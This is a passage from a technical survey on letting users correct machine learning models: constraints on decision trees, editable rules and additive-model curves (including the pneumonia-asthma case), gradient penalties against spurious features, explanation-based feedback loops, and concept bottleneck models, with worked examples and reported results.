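The requirement changes the tree much less if it applies to only one applicant. Suppose the recruiter gave the doctorate as her reason for shortlisting an applicant who also has publications and experience. A doctorate split just above that applicant's leaf adds one leaf and changes no decisions. The repair in *Talking Back*, taken literally, adds two leaves, because it puts the new split above the leaf's parent node, which is the experience split.

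This solution explains the decision poorly, however. The tree shortlists the applicant on either side of the new split, so the doctorate appears on the path but does not affect the answer. A reader who takes the path as the reason will wrongly conclude that the doctorate mattered. The recruiter could require the answer to change if the doctorate were missing, but the tree would then reject ten applicants whom the company shortlisted, and accuracy would fall to 70 of 80.

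In this example, giving doctorate extra weight in the split score either changes nothing or has the same effect as forcing it to the root. The full set of decisions has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Splitting on publications or experience reduces it by 0.311, and splitting on doctorate doesn't reduce it at all. Multiplying doctorate's reduction by a weight still gives zero. Adding a bonus of less than 0.311 has no effect either, provided the learner stops splitting once a leaf contains only one answer. A larger bonus puts doctorate at the root. *Talking Back* points out that forced top nodes effectively turn one case's criteria into global ones. This makes it hard to add a second applicant whom the recruiter chose for different reasons.

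### Constrained trees in experiments

Shati (2025), in *Interpretable and Constrained Machine Learning via Combinatorial Optimization*, translates tree building into a long list of logical conditions, adds the user's hard constraints to the list, and passes it to a general-purpose solver. With enough time, the solver either finds a tree of the given depth that meets every condition or proves that none exists.

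One such constraint sets a minimum number of training cases for every leaf, so that no leaf is based on a single odd case. Shati found that in trees of depth four, a minimum of two raised accuracy on unseen cases in nine datasets and lowered it in four. Accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on Promoter, a dataset of DNA sequences, but fell from 0.62 to 0.56 on Breast Cancer. In trees of depth two, which are less prone to overfitting, the constraint mostly did not improve accuracy.

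A slightly stricter limit can rule out every possible model. On records of 90 immunotherapy patients, requiring at least two cases per leaf raised accuracy from 0.77 to 0.81, but requiring at least five made the problem unsolvable. Shati's trees of depth four always have 16 leaves, so five cases per leaf would need 80 patients, and each training set had 72.

A second set of experiments uses feedback closer to what a recruiter might say. The task is clustering, in which a learner divides cases into groups without seeing any labels. The user names pairs of cases that belong together and pairs that belong apart, and the learner has to find a decision tree that groups or separates them accordingly. Shati drew the pairs at random and took the answers from the true groups, so this simulated user never made a mistake. Shati measured success with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect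 match with the true groups and about 0 for a random division.

A few pairs can make a large difference. On a dataset of 178 wines, the tree's index rose from 0.00 with no pairs to 0.71 with about 18. A learner that could form groups of any shape reached 0.51 with the same number. Shati conjectures that the limited structure of trees helps. A tree can only move whole regions of cases between groups, so feedback on two wines also affects many others. The advantage disappears if the true groups have shapes that don't suit trees. On Chainlink, an artificial dataset of two interlocked rings, the unrestricted learner recovered the groups perfectly with 100 pairs, while the tree reached 0.87.

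As the number of pairs grows, a small tree may be unable to satisfy them all. Shati therefore also tried them as soft constraints, where the solver satisfies as many pairs as it can. The table compares the two versions with one pair for every case in the dataset. It gives the average index and, in brackets, how many of the 20 runs produced a tree.

| Dataset | No pairs | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | "Together" pairs broken | "Apart" pairs broken |
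|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.00 | 0.94 (20) | 0.94 (20) | 0% | 0% |
| Iris | 0.60 | 0.95 (13) | 0.95 (20) | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Seeds | 0.71 | no tree (0) | 0.91 (20) | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Ionosphere | 0.01 | no tree (0) | 0.68 (20) | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| Glass | 0.23 | no tree (0) | 0.29 (20) | 14.9% | 2.8% |

On Seeds, the hard version failed in every run because of about 1% of the pairs. Real users make mistakes, as Stumpf's email study showed, and those mistakes would make such failures more common. Allowing a deeper tree is another remedy, but it doesn't always work. With one pair for every two cases, a fourth level solved all 20 runs on Chainlink, where three levels had solved none. On a dataset of spam emails, no depth from two to four was enough. On Iris, three levels already satisfied every pair, and a fourth lowered the index from 0.90 to 0.86.

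None of these experiments required a named feature on a path. The "apart" pairs come closest, because *Talking Back* also discusses reasons of the form "this case differs from that one because of A", but Shati's trees could use any feature to separate the two cases. This work did not measure what is lost by requiring A with real data and real users.

### Editing rules without retraining

A user's correction can also take effect without changing the learned model. In *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021) consider a bank that used to require loan applicants to be over 30 and now accepts them from 27. A model trained on the old decisions will keep rejecting 28-year-olds until the bank relabels its data or collects more. In their system, a separate algorithm summarises the model as if-then rules, such as "approve if age is over 30,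 income is over 50,000 and education is a master's degree". The user can add, delete or change a condition, or change the rule's answer. The system stores the old and new rules together.

A 28-year-old with the right income and degree satisfies the new rule but not the old one. The system changes her age to 31, just past the old limit, and runs the model again. In the soft version, the system uses the model's second answer, so it may still reject her because of something outside the rule, such as her debts. In the hard version, the user's rule determines the outcome.

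Daly and colleagues tested both versions on four public datasets: 958 tic-tac-toe boards, 45,211 records from a bank's marketing campaign, 569 breast tumours and 1,372 banknotes. The underlying model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. No people took part; rules learned from each full dataset stood in for the user's knowledge. The researchers recorded a correction whenever the system's rule for a case differed from these stand-in rules, which were right on 99% of the tic-tac-toe boards, 90% of the bank records, 98% of the tumours and 98% of the banknotes.

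In the first experiment, the researchers trained the model on a fifth of the data and retrained it each time another fifth arrived. The soft version improved accuracy between retrainings and beat the hard version on most datasets. The hard version did best on tic-tac-toe, where exact rules determine the right answer. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on only 2% of the data and never updated it. The soft version defers to the model, which helps only if the model is reasonably good, and it soon fell behind a competing model that was retrained after every ten new labels. The hard version quickly overtook that competitor.

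The comparison with labelling favours the rules. The simulated user learned from the entire dataset, apparently including the test cases, so each of its corrections carries far more information than a label. It also never rejects a rule that predicts well. One of its rules for the bank uses the length of the last phone call to help predict that a customer will open a deposit account. A manager deciding whom to phone would reject that rule, because the length isn't known until the call is over. Daly and colleagues also kept the corrections free of conflicts, which a bank whose staff edit rules for years would have to resolve.

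### Curves that a user can redraw

In a tree, a change near the root can affect everything below it. A generalised additive model keeps the features apart, which makes it easier to edit. For a yes-or-no question it has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of "yes" and the left-hand side is its log-odds. Each $f_i$ is a curve, learned from the data, that gives the contribution of one feature. Doctors can look at the curve for age and see how it changes the predicted risk, whatever the patient's other features. They can also redraw it without touching the other curves.

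The restriction excludes models in which one feature's effect depends on another. Suppose the company shortlisted applicants who have either publications or experience, but not both. An additive model can classify at most 60 of the 80 applicants correctly, because each feature would have to raise the score on its own and lower it when the other is present. Adding a joint term $f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$ for the two features allows the model to classify all 80 correctly. Additive models with such terms for selected pairs are called GA²Ms.

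The best-known argument for editable curves comes from a case about pneumonia patients. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) describes a mid-1990s project that predicted which patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, but the team chose logistic regression. A rule learner trained on the same data had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the team suspected that the neural network had learned this too, in a form nobody could read.

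The pattern was real. Doctors considered pneumonia patients with asthma at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. As a result, fewer of them died. A program that relied on this pattern to send them home would take away the care that had kept them alive.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (2015) with a GA²M. The data covered 46 features of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The new model also scored asthma, chest pain and a history of heart disease as protective, and it rated patients aged 105 as lower risk than those aged 95. This time, doctors could see each of these patterns in a graph. Caruana considers the model suitable for a health insurer, which presumably wants to predict outcomes under usual care, but thinks it needs repair before a hospital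 uses it to decide on admissions.

### Why the asthma column should stay

Caruana advises against deleting a suspect column before training, because this hides the problem and makes it harder to correct. Other columns can take over its role. Suppose asthma lowers a linear risk score by 0.5, and 80% of patients with an inhaler prescription have asthma, compared with 5% of those without one. The prescription itself has no effect on risk. If these are the only two columns and an analyst deletes asthma, the standard least-squares fit gives the prescription a weight of $-0.5 \times (0.80 - 0.05) = -0.375$, so three quarters of the error remains, in a column that a doctor is less likely to question.

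If the column stays, the asthma curve absorbs the effect, and a doctor can then set the curve to zero or to a positive value. The edit has to come after training, because fixing the curve at zero before fitting the others would be equivalent to deleting the column.

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for such edits. For example, a doctor can select the part of the age curve between 81 and 87 and replace an uneven stretch with a gradual rise in risk. One panel updates the model's performance measures during the edit, and another shows what kinds of patients the edit affects. A third keeps a history in which doctors can record their reasons and undo earlier changes.

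*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a successor to *GAM Changer*, describes the interface in detail. The tool shifts each curve so that its average contribution over the training data is zero, and adjusts $\beta_0$ to compensate. Caruana explains that removing an uncentred curve would bias the model's predictions.

The tool first shows the feature with the largest average contribution, ignoring sign. This is a sensible start, but dangerous features that affect few patients may appear late. For example, a condition that lowers the log-odds by 1 in one patient out of a hundred has an average contribution of only about 0.02, so it ranks far below a feature that moves everybody's log-odds by 0.1 in either direction. Caruana also describes a hospital readmission dataset with 3,956 features, which is probably too many curves for any doctor to check one by one.

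Pair terms create a further difficulty, because a pair term for age and cancer can also contain the effect of age alone. Caruana found that a learner required to make the age curve smooth will move the detail into the pair terms unless they are constrained too. The age curve then looks right, but the predictions barely change. He calls making an edit this way cheating.

### Whether an edit makes the model more accurate

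Held-out records are a poor test of the asthma edit, because those patients received the same intensive care as the patients in the training data. Suppose 6% of asthmatic patients died under intensive care and 16% would have died without it. The original model predicts 6%, and a doctor raises this to 16%. On the held-out records, the mean squared error for these patients rises from 0.056 to 0.066, so the edit seems harmful. For patients who receive ordinary care, the same edit lowers the error from 0.144 to 0.134.

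Testing the edit directly would require records of asthmatic patients who did not get the extra care, and Caruana says collecting them would be unethical. The edit therefore rests on medical judgement. His slides don't report accuracy before and after any edit, and in 2017 he still listed statistical tools for measuring the impact of edits as work in progress. A live display like the one in *GAM Changer* is more informative about edits that smooth out noise, because in those cases future patients will resemble past ones.

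### Curves that may only rise

Users often know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. A monotonicity constraint requires a curve never to fall, or never to rise, but otherwise lets the learner fit it to the data. Suppose the company shortlisted 50 of 100 applicants with two or three years of experience, but 40 of 100 with four or five. If the recruiter says that more experience should never count against anyone, the learner can replace both rates with their average, 45%. Isotonic regression, a standard method, repeats this averaging until no dips remain.

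The fitted curve is the non-falling curve closest to the observed rates, in squared distance weighted by the number of applicants. If the recruiter is right that the true curve never falls, a theorem of geometry guarantees that the fitted curve is at least as close to it, by the same measure, as the observed rates were. This holds for any sample, however small or unrepresentative.

If she is wrong, whether her feedback still improves the estimates depends on the size of the real dip and the amount of data. For two groups of $n$ applicants each, with rates near one half, a shared average has a lower expected squared error than two separate rates if the true rates differ by less than about $0.7/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 applicants in each group, she can overlook a real dip of up to about 7 percentage points and still improve the estimates. With 10,000 in each, the limit is about 0.7 points.

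The dip in pneumonia risk between ages 95 and 105 looks like a good candidate for such a constraint, since few patients are that old. Smoothing the age curve happened to remove the dip in Caruana's experiments, but he considers an explicit monotonicity constraint better. He also lists this as work in progress and gives no accuracy figures.

The same constraint would fail for asthma. If the learner must not score asthma as protective, but asthmatic patients have lower death rates in the data, it will set the asthma curve to zero during training. The model can then lower these patients' predicted risk through related columns, such as inhaler prescriptions, just as it could if somebody had deleted the asthma column.

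## Penalising a model for using the wrong reasons

Users can't correct a neural network by redrawing an age curve or rejecting a split, because its answers come from thousands or millions of weights that mean little individually. Often they can't delete a misleading input either, because in photographs it may occupy different pixels each time. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) describes models that relied on hospital tags in chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia, and on bandages to diagnose skin cancer. A doctor who finds such a reason behind a diagnosis can still object to it, and the objection can serve as a soft constraint on the learner.

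To see the reason, she needs an explanation of the individual prediction. This is usually a feature attribution, which scores each input by its importance to that prediction. One example is the input gradient, which appears in the theorems of Pukdee and colleagues. If the gradient is large at the pixels of a hospital tag, small changes to the tag would affect the diagnosis.

### The loss, term by term

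Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let users mark the inputs that should not affect a prediction. The mark $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should be irrelevant for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The learner minimises

$$L = E + \lambda_1 G + \lambda_2 W$$

where

$$E = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\ln \hat y_{nk}, \qquad W = \sum_i \theta_i^2, \qquad G = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^{2} \quad\text{with}\quad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\ln \hat y_{nk}$$

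The first term, $E$, is the prediction error. The model gives answer $k$ the probability $\hat y_{nk}$ on example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, so $E$ is small when correct answers get high probabilities. In the second term, $G$ is the gradient of the log-probabilities, squared and summed over the marked inputs only. The third term is ordinary regularisation, which keeps the model's adjustable numbers $\theta_i$ small whatever the user has marked.

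Marks can differ between examples, so a user can mark a corner as irrelevant in one picture but not in another. An example without marks adds nothing to the second term of the loss. Ross and colleagues don't require large gradients at relevant inputs, because a model far from its decision boundary should barely react to small changes even in features that matter. They also keep the constraint soft, since people's marks may be imprecise.

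### A case worked by hand

Suppose the company shortlisted all the applicants with publications and no others, and those same applicants were the only ones who came through a particular recruitment agency. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ for applicants with publications and $-1$ for those without, and let $x_2$ be $+1$ for applicants from the agency and $-1$ for all others. A logistic regression models the log-odds of being shortlisted as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The two features are always equal for past applicants, so the predictions for them depend only on $w_1 + w_2$.

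The recruiter marks the agency as irrelevant. With two possible answers, the gradient in the second term is $w_2(1-2p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "yes". The table compares three models whose weights add up to 2. It shows the error and the penalty per past applicant, with $\lambda_1 = 1$.

| Weights (publications, agency) | Prediction error | Penalty | Sum of squared weights | Probability of "yes" for a published applicant from elsewhere |
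|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0.127 | 2.320 | 4 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.127 | 0.580 | 2 | 0.50 |
| (2, 0) | 0.127 | 0 | 4 | 0.88 |

The prediction error is the same for all three. Ordinary regularisation favours (1, 1), which gives the agency as much influence as the publications and gives the new applicant an even chance. The recruiter's mark changes the preferred solution to (2, 0), provided $\lambda_2$ is small.

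The logarithm in the penalty matters because a learner could avoid a penalty on the gradient of the probability itself by becoming overconfident while still using the agency. That gradient is $w_2\,p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.105 at weights (1, 1) to about 0.0002 at (5, 5), because the probability is then so close to 0 or 1 that it barely changes. The gradient in the formula above grows from 0.76 to 5.0 between the same weights. Ross and colleagues found that penalising log-probabilities worked best in practice.

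### Accuracy with and without the planted feature

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on data with planted spurious features. In Decoy MNIST, each picture of a handwritten digit has a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training pictures but is random in the test pictures. Without the penalty, a network classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly but only 55% of the test pictures. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to the level the same network reached when trained and tested on ordinary digits, which was 96%.

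Another dataset combined measurements of tumours with measurements of iris flowers, so that both predicted the label. Average test accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test cases. When they penalised the model for using the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same with or without them in the test cases.

In both datasets the researchers knew exactly where the spurious feature was, and the remaining inputs were enough for accurate predictions. In *LIMEADE*, Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020) criticise such tests because one simple tip ("ignore the square") solves the whole problem. They doubt that the methods would work on the more complex spurious features of real data.

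The weight $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose by the usual measure, accuracy on held-out data, because those data normally contain the same spurious feature. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal. In their tests, missing this balance by a factor of ten had little effect on accuracy. With a far larger weight, the prediction error became a negligible part of the total loss, and the model did no better than random guessing.

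The penalty can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Ross and colleagues made small coloured pictures that belong to the first class if the four corners match and the three top middle pixels all differ, and to the second if neither condition holds. Either rule is enough to classify the pictures, and when no pixels were marked as irrelevant, the network always learned the corner rule. It needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy, but fewer than 100 when the researchers marked every pixel except the corners as irrelevant. Marking only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-middle rule is harder to learn because four colours allow 24 ways for three pixels to differ but only four ways for the corners to match.

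### Turning corrections into new examples

A gradient penalty works only with differentiable models. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, propose a loop called CAIPI that works with any learner. In each round, the program picks a case whose label would be informative, predicts that label and explains the prediction with a method called LIME. LIME creates many variations of the case, for instance by removing words. It records the model's prediction for each one and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model near that case.

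The user checks both the model's answer and its reason. If both are right, she does nothing. If the answer is wrong, she gives the correct label. If the answer is right but the reason is wrong, she marks the words or pixels that should not have counted. For each marked part, the program makes copies of the case that keep the label but change that part. It then adds the copies to the training set and retrains the model.

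In the recruiting example, such a copy would be an applicant who has publications and comes from outside the agency, labelled "shortlist". On this copy, the prediction error is 0.69 for the model with weights (1, 1) and 0.13 for the model with weights (2, 0). Ordinary training now favours the second model, even without a penalty on gradients.

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on 70,000 clothing pictures that contained squares like those in Decoy MNIST. Without corrections, a neural network classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. One altered copy of every training picture raised this to 82%, compared with 85% for the gradient penalty, and more copies raised it above 85%. A simulated user corrected every training picture without making mistakes. No person could do that by hand, but a program that can locate the squares could apply one general instruction to all the pictures.

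The learner must also be able to act on the correction. Teso and Kersting tried two support vector machines on the coloured pictures. Support vector machines separate classes with as wide a margin as possible. The standard version hardly responded to corrections, because its regularisation lets it keep using both rules at once. A version that favours few non-zero weights moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

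### Advice about what should count

CAIPI collects reasons from the user only when the model's answer is right, and the user can only say that a feature is irrelevant. It then trains the model on examples that keep the label but vary that feature. Lee and colleagues designed LIMEADE for advice that a feature should count for or against an answer, including when the model was wrong. LIMEADE collects or generates examples that contain the feature, labels them all as the advice implies, and retrains the model.

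Lee and colleagues tested LIMEADE on 20 image classifiers, each trained on one picture with the object and one without. Average accuracy started at 66.8%. Adding two more labelled pictures raised it by 8.2 percentage points, and using LIMEADE on the same two pictures raised it by 9.3. The researchers simulated the advice from people's outlines of the objects. LIMEADE also took similar pictures from an unlabelled collection that the comparison method did not use, which may explain some of the extra gain. When the classifiers started with ten examples, the researchers found no significant improvement, which fits the theory that restrictions help less as labels accumulate.

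The researchers also built LIMEADE into a website that recommends research papers, and 21 people used it with and without the option to ask for more or less of a topic. All 21 felt more in control with the option, and 17 trusted that version more. The participants also rated the recommendations without knowing which version had produced them, and their ratings showed no significant difference in quality. In usage logs from 30 other feeds, the advice improved the ranking of papers slightly, again mostly when the user had rated few papers.

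On the website, explaining a recommendation also conflicted with collecting advice. Once a user had asked for more papers on fairness, "fairness" became the most influential term for many papers and left the user little else to comment on. Lee and colleagues therefore made the system show some less influential terms, which gave users more to respond to but made the explanations less faithful.

### Alternating between labels and reasons

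Pukdee and colleagues accept constraints on any explanation they can score, but penalising violations directly is slow. In their experiments, computing the updates for a constraint on input gradients took 2.5 times as long as for the prediction error, and the direct method (the Lagrangian method) needs both at every step. They separate the two tasks by alternating between a student model $h$, which learns from the labels, and a teacher model $f$, which has to respect the constraint. Each round has two steps:

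$$f_{t+1} = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac1m\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \ell\big(f(x),h_t(x)\big) + \lambda\max\Big(0,\; \frac1k\sum_{\text{annotated}}\phi(f,x)-\tau\Big)$$

$$h_{t+1} = \arg\min_{h}\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell\big(h(x),y\big) + \frac1m\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\ell\big(h(x),f_{t+1}(x)\big)$$

The first step searches for a teacher whose outputs on the $m$ unlabelled inputs are close to the current student's and whose average violation $\phi$ on the $k$ annotated inputs is within the tolerance $\tau$. The second step trains a new student to fit the labels and to match the teacher's outputs on the unlabelled inputs. Only the first step uses the computationally demanding constraint, and a smaller network can serve as the teacher there. In one test, teachers with six or eight hidden units worked about as well as larger ones, but those with two or four did much worse.

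Pukdee and colleagues first trained networks to learn an artificial function of 100 inputs, giving them its exact gradient at 20 points. With few labels, the alternating method had a lower error than the Lagrangian method. Its gradients also stayed closer to the true ones on new inputs, where the Lagrangian method often broke the constraint. When they added a lot of noise to the gradients, the alternating method still worked well but the Lagrangian method did poorly.

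They then classified YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, taking approximate gradients from simple expert rules, such as treating "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. The alternating method was the most accurate for most training-set sizes. Part of its advantage comes from the unlabelled data, which the plain Lagrangian method doesn't use. With enough labels, a method that used the unlabelled data but no explanations did equally well on the artificial function. Changing the penalty weight $\lambda$ made no clear difference there. None of these experiments added a spurious feature and then removed it, so they don't test whether the method protects a model against one.

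### When the explanation misreports the model

All the methods that penalise an attribution rely on it to describe what the model does. Ghitu and colleagues argue that a gradient at a single point often doesn't describe this. Suppose a network's score is $-2$ for every shade of the grey square below 0.49 and $+2$ for every shade above 0.51, with a steep climb in between. The gradient, and therefore the penalty, is zero for every picture outside that band, even though changing the shade can reverse the answer.

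Their remedy is to penalise the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training example:

$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\,\big\|$$

Here $m$ is the user's mask, with 1 for irrelevant inputs, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so that only irrelevant inputs vary. If this maximum is at most $\delta$, changing those inputs by up to $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $\delta\varepsilon$. For the network in the example, the maximum would be large if the neighbourhood were wide enough to reach the steep climb. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues estimate it by random sampling or a gradient-based search, or calculate an upper limit. They report 20% fewer errors on test data than the best earlier methods, across two synthetic datasets and three real-world benchmarks. *Machine Learning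 from Explanations* (2025) uses a different training method and also reports better results than gradient penalties, on three datasets with strong spurious features.

A broader test gives less encouraging results for penalties on attributions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three spurious features: a coloured square, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole picture. They compared penalties on attributions outside the clothing with methods that change the training pictures, for instance by also showing the clothing without its background.

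The penalties made the explanations look much better, raising a measure of how much attribution falls on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But they raised accuracy on pictures with a random spurious feature by at most 1.6 points on average, while changing the pictures raised it by up to 4.8. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's weight by its accuracy on those same test pictures, so even these gains are probably overstated.

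They also measured accuracy with the spurious feature still in place. As the feature became more reliable in training, the unguided model did better on pictures where it was still predictive and worse on pictures where it was random. Guidance often improved accuracy on the pictures with a random feature and left it unchanged or lower where the feature was still predictive. It did not notably improve accuracy on pictures without a planted feature. A hospital that adds such a penalty may therefore see accuracy fall on its own records even when the model has become safer to use elsewhere.

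If a penalty makes a model's explanations look right but the model still uses the wrong feature, users may trust the model when they should doubt it. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three versions of the same training session, with identical predictions. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the program had learned the correct rule. This share rose to 65% when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels and fell to 12% when they did not.

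One reply is to test the explanation method on models whose reasons are known. *GridVQA-X* (2026) describes training one model to answer questions about pictures from the correct spatial relations and another to exploit planted statistical traps. An explanation method that cannot tell these two models apart is a poor basis for a constraint. Another reply is to judge a penalty by how the model behaves when the suspect feature changes, as Dembinsky and colleagues did.

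### When the model switches to another spurious feature

Suppose all the agency's applicants also use a CV template that nobody else uses, and the recruiter has marked only the agency. Ordinary regularisation then divides the weight between publications and the template, and a published applicant with neither the agency nor the template again gets a probability of 0.50. The inhaler prescription in the pneumonia data caused the same problem after somebody deleted the asthma column.

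The coloured pictures show that networks do switch in this way. When Ross and colleagues penalised the corners, the network used the top middle pixels instead. That rule happened to be valid, but the penalty would not have discouraged an invalid rule that used the same pixels.

Ross and colleagues also used the switching as a search method. They train a model, mark the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, train another model, and repeat. An expert can then compare models that are accurate for different reasons. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the accuracy on clean digits without anyone pointing out the squares. But by the last repetition, the network was using the squares again in some pictures.

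In CAIPI's loop, the user sees a new explanation after each correction and can object again, though each switch to another wrong reason takes more of her time. She can save that time by marking everything except the features she accepts, for example by outlining an object. This works less well if the spurious feature overlaps the object. In tests by Dembinsky and colleagues, showing the clothing without its background was the most effective method against squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, but it helped less against the tint, which also covered the clothing.

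Marking everything else as irrelevant also excludes useful evidence the user didn't think of. Lee and colleagues suspect this is why advice about the object's location stopped helping their classifiers after ten examples, since the background often gives information about what a picture shows.

### When feedback on a few cases does not spread

Penalising a model on a few annotated inputs may not change its behaviour on others. To make the network switch rules on the coloured pictures, Ross and colleagues needed to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty were enough if every small batch of training data included marked examples, so the number of annotations a method needs depends partly on how it uses them. Ghitu and colleagues report that their penalty works with annotations on 20% of the training examples, but annotating that share of a large collection of medical images is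 still a lot of work.

In *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations*, Behrens, Teso and Mottin (2021) let the designer decide how much feedback on one example affects predictions for others. Their system shows an answer with an explanation, and the user rates the pair. The system predicts ratings for new pairs from the ratings of similar ones, and chooses pairs whose predicted rating is high or uncertain. A function called a kernel defines how similar two combinations of case, explanation and answer are.

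If the kernel adds the similarities of the three parts, the predicted rating is a sum of separate parts, so the explanation that ranks highest for one applicant ranks highest for all. If the kernel multiplies the similarities, a rating carries over only to combinations that are alike in all three respects, so the best explanation can differ between applicants. The multiplied version can represent more kinds of user, but it will usually need more ratings because each one carries over to fewer cases. The system chooses its pairs with an algorithm by Krause and Ong. They proved in 2011 that the average shortfall from the best possible rating goes to zero over time if the user's standards stay fixed and the kernel can represent them. Behrens and colleagues add only initial experiments on one real and one synthetic dataset.

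LIMEADE limits how widely it applies a user's advice by giving less weight to examples that differ from the case the user commented on. Lee and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for more papers about BERT, a language model. In biology papers, "BERT" often refers to a gene, so the same advice would be wrong there.

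## Making predictions pass through concepts that people name

A radiologist who grades arthritis in a knee looks for bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. She can easily say whether an X-ray shows them. To correct a network's attribution, however, she would have to mark pixels on each image. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the learner around the terms she already uses. Their model predicts a fixed list of named concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Two functions do this:

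$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c) = f(g(x))$$

The concept predictor $g$ turns an input $x$ into $k$ scores, one per concept, and $f$ turns the scores into an answer. The search space contains only functions that compute the answer from these scores. Training examples need concept labels as well as answers, but new inputs need neither.

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the model. An independent bottleneck learns $g$ from inputs and concept labels, and $f$ from the true concepts and the answers. A sequential bottleneck learns $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the predicted concepts, so that $f$ can adapt to the mistakes of $g$. A joint bottleneck trains both at once by minimising

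$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ measures errors in the answer and $L_{C_j}$ errors in concept $j$. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, this becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has no fixed meaning. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the sequential version. In joint training, then, the route through the list is a hard constraint, but the meaning of each concept is only a soft one.

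### Correcting one concept

Suppose the recruiter's program reads CVs as plain text and scores two concepts, publications and experience. Its final function gives the log-odds of being shortlisted as $-6 + 4c_{\text{pub}} + 4c_{\text{exp}}$. One applicant gets 0.9 for experience, but she lists her articles under "selected writings", so $g$ gives her only 0.2 for publications. The log-odds are $-6 + 0.8 + 3.6 = -1.6$, a probability of 0.17, and the program rejects her. The recruiter notices the low publications score and sets it to 1. The log-odds rise to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83, so the program shortlists her.

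Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. Unlike a correction in CAIPI, it changes one prediction but not the model, so the next CV with the same heading will cause the same mistake. It also works only if the answer depends on the score, so changing a concept has no effect in a network that predicts concepts and answers side by side.

### The first results

Koh and colleagues tested the idea on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. They also tested it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour.

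| Model | Knee grade (root-mean-square error) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |

On the knees the restriction cost nothing, and a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. A calculation for linear models suggests when to expect this. With $d$ inputs, and noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$ in the concepts and $\sigma_Y^2$ in the answer, the estimation error of an independent bottleneck, as a fraction of the standard model's, is in the limit of many examples at most

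$$\frac{(k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2}$$

If there are a tenth as many concepts as inputs, and the concepts' noise variance is a tenth of the answer's, this is 0.18. The calculation assumes that the concepts contain everything the answer depends on.

To simulate interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts per knee lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct, presumably because its $f$ was trained on true concepts. But a joint model with a very small $\lambda$ became slightly worse when given the true concepts. A linear $f$ also gained less from corrections than a small neural network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

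They also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had its own kind of background in training but a different kind in the test. The standard network got 62.7% of the test pictures wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. Each concept occurs in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor predictor of the concept. Another list of concepts might protect less against changes in background.

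### Letting users decide what belongs to a concept

In these models $g$ is itself an opaque network, and somebody has to label the concepts in thousands of cases. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, avoid both problems for data made of counts, such as how often each diagnosis or drug appears in a patient's records. In their method a concept is a list of features, and it is present if at least one of them occurs:

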